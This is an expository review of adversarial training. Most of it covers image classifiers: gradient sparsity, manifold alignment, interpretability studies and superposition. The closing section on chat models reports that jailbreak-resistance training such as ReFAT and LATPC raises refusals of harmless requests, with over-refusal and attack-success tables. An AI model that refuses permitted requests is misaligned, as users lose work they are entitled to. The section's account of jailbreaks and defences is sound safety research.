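Here ∇f(x) is the gradient of the model's output, α is the limit of λ/ε, and the complexity of f is the least weight decay with which a network of this kind can represent it. For ℓ2 attacks, the ℓ2 norm replaces the ℓ1 norm. The budget ε has to shrink slowly enough as the number of examples n grows. One permitted choice is to use as many neurons as examples and set ε = λ = n^(−1/3), which gives a budget of 0.1 for 1,000 examples and 0.01 for a million.

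The theorem applies only if training finds the best weights or comes very close, and if weight decay shrinks in step with the budget. The objective is the same as in ordinary adversarial training only for particular losses, and otherwise resembles TRADES. Lunk and colleagues have no proof for deep networks in general.

The theorem also requires the data to cover every point of the input region, which limits how much it explains. With the cross-entropy loss, only one function then achieves the lowest loss, because the model's probabilities have to equal the true ones everywhere. The gradient term can't favor a sparser function that fits equally well, because there isn't one, and the theorem doesn't imply that the single best-fitting function has sparse gradients. The preference for sparsity matters when many functions fit equally well, as in the three-pixel example, or when the budget is large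 enough for training to fit the data less closely.

The experiments support the sparsity argument better than the proof does. Lunk and colleagues measured sparsity in ways that include the share of gradient values below a threshold, but that share also rises when the whole gradient shrinks. A fairer measure is Hoyer sparsity, which does not depend on the gradient's size. For a gradient with d values, it is

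(√d − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂) / (√d − 1).

It is 0 when all values are equally large and 1 when only one is nonzero. For the three models in the example, it is 0.02, 0.53 and 1.

In ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the Hoyer sparsity of the gradients rose with the ℓ∞ budget. With ℓ2 training, it fell slightly as the budget grew, although those networks also became more robust. Increasing weight decay had almost no effect. In the ResNet-50 models that Salman and colleagues trained on ImageNet, sparsity also rose with the ℓ∞ budget. In small networks that told frogs from ships, it was 0.12 after standard training and 0.20 after ℓ∞ adversarial training. Sparse gradients therefore seem to come from the norm that limits the attack, not from robustness itself. The gradients are sparse only in a loose sense, since most of their values are very small but few are exactly zero.

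### Gradients along the data manifold

Sparsity alone does not make a picture meaningful, because a few scattered dots are sparse too. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers an explanation based on the data manifold. Nearly all combinations of pixel values look like static, and the data manifold is the thin, curved surface among them where natural images lie. Some small changes to a photograph keep it on this surface and produce another plausible picture, such as one where a dog's ear is slightly longer. Most changes, such as adding static, move it off the surface.

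Their first theorem shows that when small random noise is equally strong in all directions, the average squared change in a model's output is proportional to the squared length of its gradient. Likewise, the part of the change due to off-manifold noise is proportional to the squared length of the gradient's off-manifold part. A model that responds little to off-manifold noise must therefore have a gradient that lies almost entirely along the manifold, and following that gradient changes the image in plausible ways.

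In the three-pixel example, the manifold is the line through (1, 0.5, 0) and (−1, −0.5, 0). With the weights (0.6, 0.8, −0.7), 46% of the gradient's squared length is off the manifold. With (0.8, 0.4, 0), none of it is, because these weights point along the line.

The theorem comes close to restating one property as another. It does not explain why robust training should reduce off-manifold sensitivity in particular, when the attacks and penalties treat all directions alike. Srinivas and colleagues argue that a model needs some on-manifold sensitivity to tell the classes apart, so removing it raises the ordinary loss. Off-manifold sensitivity does not help reduce the loss on real images, so training can remove it without raising that loss. They acknowledge that they have not proved this for neural networks.

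The researchers tested the idea by training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods, including a gradient penalty, randomized smoothing and ℓ2 adversarial training, each at many strengths. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and measured how much each classifier's output changed under on-manifold and off-manifold noise of the same size.

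They also replaced judgement by eye with a measurement. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, provides an estimate of the direction in which an image becomes more typical of its class. Srinivas and colleagues compared this direction with the classifier's gradient using LPIPS, a similarity measure that agrees well with human judgements. As they increased the strength of the robust training, the networks passed through three regimes:

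- **Weak robustness.** The networks are accurate, but respond more to off-manifold than to on-manifold noise, and their gradients look like noise.
- **Bayes-aligned robustness.** Off-manifold sensitivity has fallen and on-manifold sensitivity has hardly changed. Accuracy is still good, and the gradients are most similar to the diffusion model's direction. The name refers to the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best that anyone could build with full knowledge of the data.
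- **Excessive robustness.** On-manifold sensitivity falls as well. Accuracy drops steeply, and the gradients become less similar to the diffusion model's direction.

The methods gave similar curves. On ImageNet images of 64 × 64 pixels, very robust networks again lost both accuracy and alignment, so more robustness does not always make gradients more meaningful. The location of the peak is less certain because the diffusion model's direction depends on the noise level at which Srinivas and colleagues computed it. With a different noise level, alignment might peak at a different robustness.

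They also proved that the gradients of a Bayes-optimal classifier highlight only the "signal", the parts of an image that carry information about the class. In a test, they added a letter "A", unrelated to the label, to images of handwritten digits. An adversarially trained network's sensitivity to noise on the letter, relative to noise on the digit, was much lower than a standard network's. But a spurious cue outside the object, such as the sand around camels, also carries information about the class, so an ideal classifier for such data would have gradients there too.

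*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) still relies on this explanation to justify using adversarially trained networks in its search for realistic changes that alter a classifier's answer. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports a related pattern in the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a concept, most of which look like noise to people. It finds that this set has fewer dimensions in more robust networks.

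### Do the two explanations conflict?

In both explanations, the noise in a standard model's gradient comes from sensitivity that does not help the model fit its data, and robust training removes that sensitivity. The ℓ1 penalty also explains why the gradients shrink so much, and why they become sparse after ℓ∞ training but not after ℓ2 training. It does not explain why gradients also look meaningful after ℓ2 training or randomized smoothing, which do not push them towards sparsity. The off-manifold account explains those cases, and also suggests why following the gradient produces a plausible picture and why too much robustness spoils the effect.

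They differ on what ℓ∞ training leaves in the gradient. In the three-pixel example, it leads to the weights (1, 0, 0), which give a gradient with an off-manifold share of 20%. That is less than the noisy model's 46% but more than the zero that ℓ2 training reaches. If the same holds for photographs, ℓ∞ training should move gradients closer to the manifold but not fully onto it, because it concentrates them on the strongest pixels. Srinivas and colleagues trained their own adversarial networks only against ℓ2 attacks, so their CIFAR-10 results do not test this. A direct test would compare the off-manifold share in ℓ∞-trained and ℓ2-trained networks with similar accuracy.

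The two theories also make opposite assumptions about the data. Lunk and colleagues' theorem requires data everywhere in the input region, while Srinivas and colleagues assume that all images lie on a thin surface within it. The second assumption is more realistic for photographs. Under it, the data don't determine the model's behaviour off the surface, so a penalty on gradients has much more influence over that behaviour. The informal argument for the ℓ1 penalty may therefore apply to photographs better than the theorem built on that argument.

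### Training for aligned gradients directly

If robust training produces aligned gradients, the reverse may also hold. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers to have aligned gradients without using any attacks. Their loss is

cross-entropy + λ × sum over classes of [ 1 − cos(gradient of the class score, target gradient) ].

The cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way, whatever their lengths. Computing it requires a target gradient for every training image and every class, and Ganz and colleagues tried four sources. For three of them, they subtracted the training image from a representative of the class, so that the gradient pointed from the image towards the representative. The representative was one arbitrary image of the class, the mean of all its images, or the image of the class nearest to the training image.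 The fourth source was a diffusion model, which gave the direction in which a slightly noisy version of the image becomes more likely to belong to the class.

They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean (%) | Robust, ℓ2 0.5 (%) | Robust, ℓ∞ 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Target: one image | 79.46 | 46.63 | 13.50 |
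| Target: class mean | 81.41 | 47.25 | 11.24 |
| Target: nearest neighbour | 80.65 | 42.12 | 7.51 |
| Target: diffusion model | 78.56 | 55.39 | 23.97 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.49 | 56.57 | 37.59 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.79 | 60.82 | 19.63 |

All four targets made the network far more robust than standard training did, but lowered clean accuracy by 12 to 15 points. A larger λ gave clearer gradients and more robustness. The pattern held on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, the diffusion targets gave 29.3% robust accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, compared with 30.5% for ℓ2 adversarial training. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, they gave 66.0% and adversarial training gave 46.0%. The adversarially trained networks here may not be the strongest possible, since Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 had about nine points more robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the ℓ∞-trained network.

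It is less clear that the gradients' appearance caused the robustness. To first order, an ℓ2 attacker can shift a score by ε times the length of its gradient, whatever the gradient looks like, and the cosine controls only the gradient's direction. If the networks became harder to attack, the training must also have made the differences between class scores change more slowly with the input, and the targets could have caused this in ways that don't depend on how the gradients look.

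The diffusion targets probably carried some robustness already. They are the gradients of an ideal classifier for noisy images, which cannot depend on fine details that the noise hides. A network trained to match those gradients is therefore learning from a teacher that is already insensitive to small changes. Ganz and colleagues set aside earlier work that copied gradients from adversarially trained teachers because it would make the argument circular. Their diffusion model was not trained on adversarial examples, but a weaker form of the same objection applies to it.

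The simpler targets have no such teacher. However, if a score's gradient always points from the image towards a fixed representative, the score rises steadily as the image gets closer to that representative. A classifier built from such scores picks the nearest representative, and its answer changes only gradually as the image changes. The choice of representative mattered surprisingly little. One arbitrary photograph, background included, gave about as much robustness as the class mean. The difference would probably be larger if meaningful content were essential. A good test would be to replace the representatives with fixed random patterns, which mean nothing to people. If the network still became robust, the gradients' appearance would not be the cause of the robustness.

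Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried an even simpler target on ImageNet, training Swin-B so that its class-score gradients pointed in the direction of the image's edges. Robust accuracy at 4/255 rose from zero to 35.02%, about 60% of what adversarial training achieved, and clean accuracy was 76.80%. They take this as evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness.

But the edge target is the same for every class, which allows another explanation. Training can meet the target either by making all the class scores rise and fall together more steeply along the edges, or by shrinking the differences between their gradients. The first doesn't change the model's predictions or its vulnerability to attack, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The second makes the model harder to attack, whether or not people find the gradients meaningful. Two of the paper's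 other results fit this explanation. The loss gradient, which also depends only on differences between scores, had a weaker correlation with edges in this model (+0.39) than the saliency map did (+0.61). And aligning the loss gradient or the saliency map with the edges, instead of the class-score gradients, did not give good results.

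## Are adversarially trained models easier to understand?

When people call adversarially trained models more interpretable, they often mean only that the explanations look better, for example that a gradient shows the outline of a bird rather than noise. They may also mean that the explanations are faithful, so the highlighted pixels are the ones the model's answer depends on. Or they may mean that people can use the explanations to predict what the model will do, or to find and correct its mistakes.

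Any of these claims can be true without the others. A program that outlined the main object in every photograph would produce attractive maps, but they would reveal nothing about a model that relies on the background. Someone who believed the maps would wrongly expect the model to work as well when the background changed.

### What people think of the maps

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate saliency maps for 20 test images, ten from CIFAR-10 and ten from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Each image came with maps from three networks, and the students did not know which network had produced which map. One network had standard training, another had adversarial training, and the third was adversarially trained with an extra block near its input that blurs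 the network's internal image and adds the result back to the original.

The students rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One was that the explanation gave enough information to understand the model's decision, and the other was that it made them trust the classification. At the end, they saw the three maps side by side and chose the one they found easiest to understand.

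| | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information (mean rating) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust (mean rating) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |

The standard and adversarially trained networks are a matched pair, and their ratings differ by about one point on both questions. The smoothed network is not an exact match because it has a few extra weights. Raters clearly preferred its maps in the side-by-side comparison but reported almost no additional trust. Bhusal and colleagues did not train a standard network with the smoothing block, so it is unclear how much the block would help without adversarial training.

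The trust ratings do not show that the students understood the models better. On clean images, the adversarially trained networks made about twice as many errors as the standard ones, with accuracies of 79.9% against 89.9% on Fashion-MNIST and 80.5% against 90.9% on CIFAR-10. The students trusted the less accurate models' classifications more, apparently because the maps looked cleaner. A study could test understanding by hiding the model's answer and asking people to predict it from the map, or by asking them to pick out the images that the model gets wrong.

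### Faithfulness and stability

Bhusal and colleagues also measured the maps' faithfulness without human raters. They removed the pixels a map marked as most important, filled the gaps with noisy estimates from the surrounding pixels, and measured how far the model's performance fell. A larger drop means the model relied more on those pixels. They tested maps made from plain gradients, the kind the students had rated, and from integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one. The third dataset, ImageNette, contains ten ImageNet classes.

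The table also gives an instability score, where lower is better. It compares how much a map changes with how much the model's output scores change when the image is altered slightly but the predicted class stays the same.

| Data and type of map | Faithfulness, standard | Faithfulness, adversarial | Faithfulness, smoothed | Instability, standard | Instability, adversarial | Instability, smoothed |
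|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, gradient | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST, integrated | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10, integrated | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| ImageNette, gradient | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| ImageNette, integrated | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

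Adversarial training hardly changed the faithfulness of plain gradients, although it raised the students' ratings of them by a full point. Faithfulness improved more for integrated gradients on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. Even these gains are hard to interpret, because a model that handles missing pixels badly in general gets a high score for every map. Subtracting the drop caused by removing random pixels would make the comparison fairer.

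The results on stability are mixed. When Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to the images, the maps of adversarially trained networks changed less than those of standard networks, and smoothing reduced the changes further. But adversarial training raised the instability score in all six rows of the table. They conclude that adversarial training can make explanations change even when the model's output barely changes.

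This is possible because adversarial training limits how far the output moves, while the stability of a gradient map depends on how fast the slope changes. The function 0.01 sin(100x), for example, never moves by more than 0.02, but its slope swings between +1 and −1. For a one-layer model with output H(w·x), Bhusal and colleagues proved that

change in the gradient ≤ (largest |H″|) × ‖w‖² × change in the image,

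where H″ is the curvature of H. Smoothing the network's internal image is meant to reduce this curvature.

However, the instability score may be worse for adversarially trained networks simply because their outputs are steadier. Suppose an alteration changes a standard model's map by 30% and its output scores by 3, a ratio of 10. If the same alteration changes a robust model's map by 12% and its output scores by 1, the ratio is 12, even though its map and output scores both change less. The formula also divides each pixel's change by that pixel's original value. Adversarial training produces sparser maps, so tiny changes in near-zero values can count as very large ones.

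### Do gradients mark the evidence?

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether pixels with large gradients carry more information about the class than pixels with small ones. They ranked the pixels of each image by the size of a trained model's gradient, then made one version of the dataset that kept only the top-ranked pixels, say the top 10%, and another that kept only the bottom 10%. They trained a new network of the same architecture on each version and subtracted the accuracy of the network trained on bottom-ranked pixels from that of the network trained on top-ranked pixels. The difference should be positive if the pixels with large gradients are more useful, negative if those with small gradients are, and about zero if the ranking is random.

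The test covered SVHN, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, using several architectures. Gradients from standard networks passed on SVHN but failed badly on the other datasets. Gradients from adversarially trained networks passed fairly consistently, with both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training.

A weakness of this test is that the new network learns from whatever information remains in the image, which may not be what the original model used. The mask itself may also reveal the class. If the retained pixels trace the outline of a shoe, a new network could recognise the shoe from the outline alone.

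To avoid relying on retrained networks, Shah and colleagues made BlockMNIST, a dataset where the location of the evidence is known. Each image has two blocks stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten digit that determines the class, and the other contains an uninformative square pattern that is the same in every image. The gradients of standard networks highlighted both blocks, while those of networks adversarially trained against ℓ2 perturbations highlighted only the digit.

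Shah and colleagues call this error in standard networks "feature leakage." In other images the digit appears where this image has the square, so the network stays sensitive to that area even when the area contains no evidence. They proved that leakage occurs in very wide standard networks with one hidden layer trained on a simplified version of the data.

A gradient in the uninformative block correctly shows that the network would respond to a small change there, but it misleads anyone who takes it to show what evidence this particular answer was based on. Adversarial training seems to reduce this irrelevant sensitivity, making a simple gradient map a better guide to the evidence. This is a stronger result than finding that the maps look better, though BlockMNIST images are much simpler than photographs.

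Another test uses counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change for the model to give a different answer, such as what would turn a 1 into a 2. *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?* (Senthilkumar, 2024), a bachelor's thesis, compared small networks trained in the standard way with networks given three increasingly strong forms of adversarial training. Its search for counterfactuals favoured inputs that fit what the network had learned about the target class, and it then measured how close these inputs were to real examples of that class.

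On MNIST, counterfactuals from adversarially trained networks were closer to real digits, and training with stronger attacks brought them closer still. On a table of Californian house prices, the benefit appeared near the decision boundary but not reliably further into the target class. Senthilkumar suggests that adversarial training may have moved the inputs that are most typical according to the network away from the real data. The benefit on images may therefore not extend to other kinds of data.

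### Predicting what a unit responds to

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, measured how well people can predict what activates individual units. A unit is usually one channel of a layer, and each channel applies the same filter across the whole image. Participants saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs activates it more, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

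The study covered nine networks, including a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For each network, at least 63 participants judged 84 randomly chosen units, and about 30 people saw each unit. When the example images were real photographs, participants were right about 80% of the time, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. When the examples were synthetic, participants did significantly better with the adversarially trained ResNet-50 than with the standard one. They did about as well only with GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the study.

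The advantage of adversarial training was much clearer with synthetic examples than with real photographs, probably because of how synthetic examples are made. The method follows the gradient to increase a unit's activation, and the gradients of adversarially trained networks lead to more recognisable features. Real photographs don't depend on gradients. Adversarial training therefore seems to improve the synthetic examples more than it makes the units themselves easier to understand. Real photographs were still more helpful than synthetic examples for every network, including the adversarially trained one.

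This comes closer to testing understanding than asking people how much they trust a map, but predicting one unit's response is much easier than predicting a network's answer. The two photographs were also the ones that activated the unit most and least in the whole ImageNet set, and participants did much worse when Zimmermann and colleagues chose less extreme photographs.

### Superposition

A network would be easier to study if each neuron stood for one recognisable feature, such as fur or a wheel, but many neurons respond to several unrelated features. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons and interfere with one another.

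For example, a network can store three features in two neurons by giving them directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, the network multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching number in the feature's direction, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. If only the first feature is present, the activity is (1, 0) and the totals are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the network correctly reads 1, 0 and 0. If the second and third are present together, the activity is (−1, 0) and the network reads 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so both seem half as strong as they are.

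Superposition works well if most features are absent from most images, because features then rarely interfere with each other. But it makes single neurons ambiguous. If the first neuron has an activity of −0.5, a person looking at that neuron alone can't tell whether the second or the third feature is present.

Interference might also help an attacker. Suppose 50 other features each overlap slightly with a target feature, so that raising any of them by 1 raises the target's reading by 0.1. An attacker who raises all 51 features by 0.02 adds 0.02 to the reading directly and 50 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.10 through interference. Networks can learn to filter out small amounts of interference, but an attacker can coordinate many small changes until the total is too large to filter out. If this is an important cause of adversarial examples, adversarial training should reduce superposition and make neurons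 easier to interpret.

### Toy models with 100 features

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea in a toy model that compresses 100 artificial features into 20 hidden units and tries to reconstruct them. Because they knew the features, they could measure superposition directly. They summed the squares of all the weights, which roughly counts the features the model represents, and divided by the number of hidden units. A result above one means features must share units.

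They first varied how often each feature was present in the data. Rarer features led to more superposition, and models with more superposition were generally easier to attack. The exception was when features formed pairs that pointed in opposite directions. In these pairs, each feature pushes the other's reading below zero, and the model replaces negative readings with zero, so the interference does less harm.

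This experiment does not completely isolate the effect of superposition, because changing how often features appear also changes the test data. Gorton and Lewis expect that this made the effect look smaller than it is. They then compared standard and adversarial training at the same feature frequency. Adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability, and the average interference between features was about half as large in a robust model as in a standard one. The robust models were often harder to attack than expected from their amount of superposition, so the arrangement of the features probably matters too.

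Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same toy model to study which features adversarial training removes. The idea is that a model drops the fragile features an attacker can easily reverse, so fewer features share the hidden units. Elimadi designated 30 of the 100 features as robust and the other 70 as non-robust. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at each of four levels of sparsity (how rarely features are present). The standard model kept all 100 features at two of those levels.

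The exact match is less surprising than it looks, because Elimadi gave the two groups of features very different sizes. Multiplying the robust features by 6.0 and the non-robust ones by 0.2 meant that a non-robust feature could never exceed 0.2. The attack budget was 10% of the average input length, which depends almost entirely on the robust features. The budget came to about 0.9 to 1.4, roughly five to seven times the largest possible value of a non-robust feature. The attacker could therefore easily erase or fake a non-robust feature, but not a robust one, which was always above 4.6 when present. The experiment shows that adversarial training discards features that are tiny compared with the attack, but not that real networks contain two such clearly separated groups.

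Elimadi picked the four sparsity levels from the range in which adversarial training consistently removes more features than standard training does, so finding that effect at all four levels is not independent evidence for it.

Elimadi also reports that dropped features interfere more than retained ones, but the printed formula does not measure this. For the 20 × 100 weight matrix W, it computes WWᵀ, a 20 × 20 table comparing hidden units. Comparing the 100 features would require WᵀW, a 100 × 100 table. The code may have used the right order, but Elimadi normalised the weights first, and because a dropped feature's weights are close to zero, normalising them mostly magnifies noise. The count of dropped features does not depend on this formula.

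### Evidence from ImageNet networks

Nobody knows the true features of a network trained on photographs, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activity from a large set of candidate features, using only a few at a time. Gorton and Lewis trained such autoencoders on ImageNet networks from Salman and colleagues' collection, with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. When the autoencoder could use 8, 16 or 32 features at a time, it reconstructed the activity of more robust networks more accurately. They take this as a sign of less superposition, since the activity of a network that packs in more features should be harder to reconstruct from only a few.

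They say they can't think of another explanation for the lower error, but there is at least one. A robust network might have as many features but use fewer of them on each image. Its activity would then be easier to reconstruct, even if its features shared neurons just as much. The robust networks also had lower clean accuracy, and a network that distinguishes less in an image may have less to represent.

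It is also not certain which network they used. They call it a ResNet-18 but give the widths of its four main stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels, which are the widths of a ResNet-50. A ResNet-18's stages range from 64 to 512 channels.

Another experiment counted the autoencoder features that were active on clean and attacked images. In the last stage, the number rose from 126 on clean images to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under the one-step attack. This fits the idea that strong attacks activate many interfering features. But PGD images may also produce unusual activity in the last stage that the autoencoder needs many features to represent, so the result does not show that superposition makes the attack possible.

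### When adversarial training adds features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can also increase the number of features. They train a sparse autoencoder on each layer and calculate each feature's share of the total activity, pᵢ. The effective number of features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

F = exp(−sum of pᵢ ln pᵢ).

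Two features with equal shares give F = 2. If the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is about 0.325 and F is about 1.4, because the weaker feature counts for less. Dividing F by the number of neurons N gives the measure of superposition, so a layer with 100 neurons and 200 effective features scores 2. In toy models with known features, the measure correlated at 0.94 with the reference values.

F depends on the autoencoder's settings and is not a literal count of features. It measures how evenly activity is spread over features, not how much those features overlap, so a score below one does not prove that every feature has its own neuron. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend using it only for comparisons under identical settings. Both networks in a matched pair have the same N, so any change in the score comes from F.

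They trained networks of different sizes with and without PGD examples and varied the difficulty of the task. "Small" and "large" in the table refer to networks with one hidden layer:

| Network | Data | Effect of adversarial training on F |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected and convolutional | MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two classes | Rises, up to double |
| Fully connected and convolutional | MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, three classes | Often rises with a small budget, then falls with larger ones |
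| Fully connected and convolutional | MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, ten classes | Falls, by up to 60% |
| Small (8 neurons or filters) | MNIST | Falls, whatever the number of classes |
| Large (512 neurons or 64 filters) | MNIST | Rises, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18, normal width | CIFAR-10 | Falls by up to half in early layers, rises up to fourfold in late ones |
| ResNet-18, quarter width | CIFAR-10 | Falls less in early layers, no rise in late ones |

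Feature counts fell more or rose less on Fashion-MNIST, the harder of the two greyscale sets, than on MNIST. Bereska and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how much capacity the task leaves spare. A network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, but otherwise it has to lose some features. They also report exceptions, such as fully connected networks that sometimes had fewer features with two classes than with three.

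Some of the measured increases may come from the attacks on the test images rather than from training. To estimate the overall trends, Bereska and colleagues combined measurements on clean and attacked images, and used stronger attacks for networks trained with larger budgets. If attacks activate additional features, as Gorton and Lewis found, this method would overstate how many features adversarial training adds. That bias would not explain the measured decreases, or why the effect changes direction with network size.

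The conflict with Gorton and Lewis may be smaller than it appears. Their toy model had to fit 100 features into 20 units, and their real networks had to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes. Both tasks leave little spare capacity, so Bereska and colleagues' account would also predict fewer features in these cases. A lower reconstruction error is a different result from a smaller F, so applying both measures to the same networks would show whether the findings agree.

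### One size can give the wrong general answer

The difference between the two models in a matched pair may depend on their shared size. On MNIST, a matched pair of networks with eight hidden neurons would show that adversarial training removes features, while a pair with 512 would show that it adds them. Averaging the differences from the two pairs could give a result near zero and hide both effects.

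The same number of neurons can provide ample capacity for one task and too little for another, and adversarial training uses some of that capacity. A study of superposition therefore needs matched pairs of standard and adversarially trained models at several sizes, ideally on more than one task.

It should also report the layers separately. Bereska and colleagues weighted each layer by its number of parameters to get one figure per network. About three-quarters of ResNet-18's parameters are in its last stage, so the overall figure mostly reflects the increase in features in the late layers rather than the decrease in the early ones.

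A network with fewer features is not necessarily easier for people to understand. Bereska and colleagues point out that the network might replace features that mean nothing to people with a larger number of meaningful ones, so interpretability could improve while F rises. They did not measure whether people understood the features. Repeating Zimmermann and colleagues' test on matched pairs of several widths would show whether people predict units better when adversarial training removes features, when it adds them, or in neither case.

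## Do the same side effects appear in language models?

In most tests, adversarially trained chat models lose little general knowledge but refuse more harmless requests. The usual purpose of the training is to make them refuse harmful requests, even ones worded to get around refusals. That goal differs from classifying images correctly, so only some of the earlier findings have a direct counterpart in text.

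### An early defence against word changes

An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but can change a word only by replacing it with another. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) studied a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker could replace every word with one of up to eight similar words, which gives a typical review about 10³¹ permitted versions.

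Searching these versions at every training step would have been too slow, so Jia and colleagues used a method related to adversarial training. A network represents each word as a list of numbers. For each number, they found the range of values that the permitted substitutes could produce, then passed these ranges through the network to calculate an upper bound on the worst-case loss. They trained the network to reduce a combination of this bound and the ordinary loss.

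Robust training raised a film-review classifier's accuracy under attack from 7.9% to 75.0%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 89% to 81%. Training on random word substitutions instead gave only 35.2% accuracy under attack. The robust classifier got only 86% of its training reviews right, and making it deeper or wider didn't help. Sanyal and colleagues' robust image classifiers also fitted their training data less well. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, robust training lowered clean accuracy from 83% to 79%.

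### Training a chat model to refuse under attack

A chat model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make the model answer a harmful request that it would normally refuse. *MixAT* (2025), which compares several defences, gives a common form of the training loss for one example of each kind:

loss = ln P(harmful answer | attacked request) − ln P(refusal | attacked request) − ln P(usual answer | ordinary request).

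The first two terms make the model refuse the attacked request, and the third keeps it answering ordinary ones. The attack can change the text, but finding effective changes is slow. R2D2, a method that does this, needs over 100 hours of GPU time for a model with seven billion parameters. Perturbing the numbers that represent the tokens, as one would perturb pixels, takes less compute.

Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's internal activations instead. The attack replaces the activation h at some layer with h + λv, where v is a unit vector and λ sets the size of the shift. Some methods search for the direction v that makes a particular harmful answer most likely. ReFAT uses the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests, and shifts the activations on harmful requests towards those on harmless ones. The trainer then updates the weights so that the model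 refuses despite the shift. The perturbed activations may not correspond to any text that a user could type.

### The same models before and after

*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared defences on four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. For each chat model, every defence starts from the same finished model, so the versions being compared share their original training as well as their architecture.

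Their own method, LATPC, perturbs only the activation values that differ most consistently between harmful and harmless requests. When the model is in use, LATPC also applies a correction called "post-aware calibration", which detects harmless requests that the model treats as harmful and moves their activations towards those of ordinary requests. This correction reduces refusals and is unrelated to calibration in the sense of confidence matching accuracy.

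In the table, MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Over-refusal is the share of 130 harmless but suspicious-looking requests from OR-Bench that the model refuses. Attack success is the mean success rate across five kinds of jailbreak. Safety fine-tuning teaches safe responses without an adversary, which makes it a useful control.

| Model | Training | MMLU (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Attack success (%) |
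|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Original | 62.6 | 10.0 | 37.3 |
| Llama3-8B | Safety fine-tuning | 62.9 | 18.6 | 29.3 |
| Llama3-8B | ReFAT | 62.4 | 29.2 | 22.5 |
| Llama3-8B | LATPC | 63.1 | 26.2 or 36.2 | 6.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 54.9 | 22.5 | 78.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Safety fine-tuning | 53.8 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Mistral-7B | ReFAT | 54.9 | 45.7 | 57.0 |
| Mistral-7B | LATPC | 53.5 | 45.0 | 25.1 |
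| Gemma-7B | Original | 48.3 | 13.1 | 25.7 |
| Gemma-7B | Safety fine-tuning | 49.2 | 23.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemma-7B | ReFAT | 48.3 | 23.8 | 14.2 |
| Gemma-7B | LATPC | 49.0 | 33.1 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | Original | 68.3 | 28.5 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | Safety fine-tuning | 68.1 | 30.2 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | ReFAT | 68.2 | 31.0 | 52.8 |
| Qwen2-7B | LATPC | 68.1 | 29.7 | 42.4 |

MMLU scores changed by at most 1.4 points, and safety fine-tuning alone changed them by about as much. Llama3-8B's score on a test of factual questions rose from 52.4 to 60.0 with LATPC, but it also rose to 59.9 with safety fine-tuning, so the gain probably came from the extra training data and not from the adversary.

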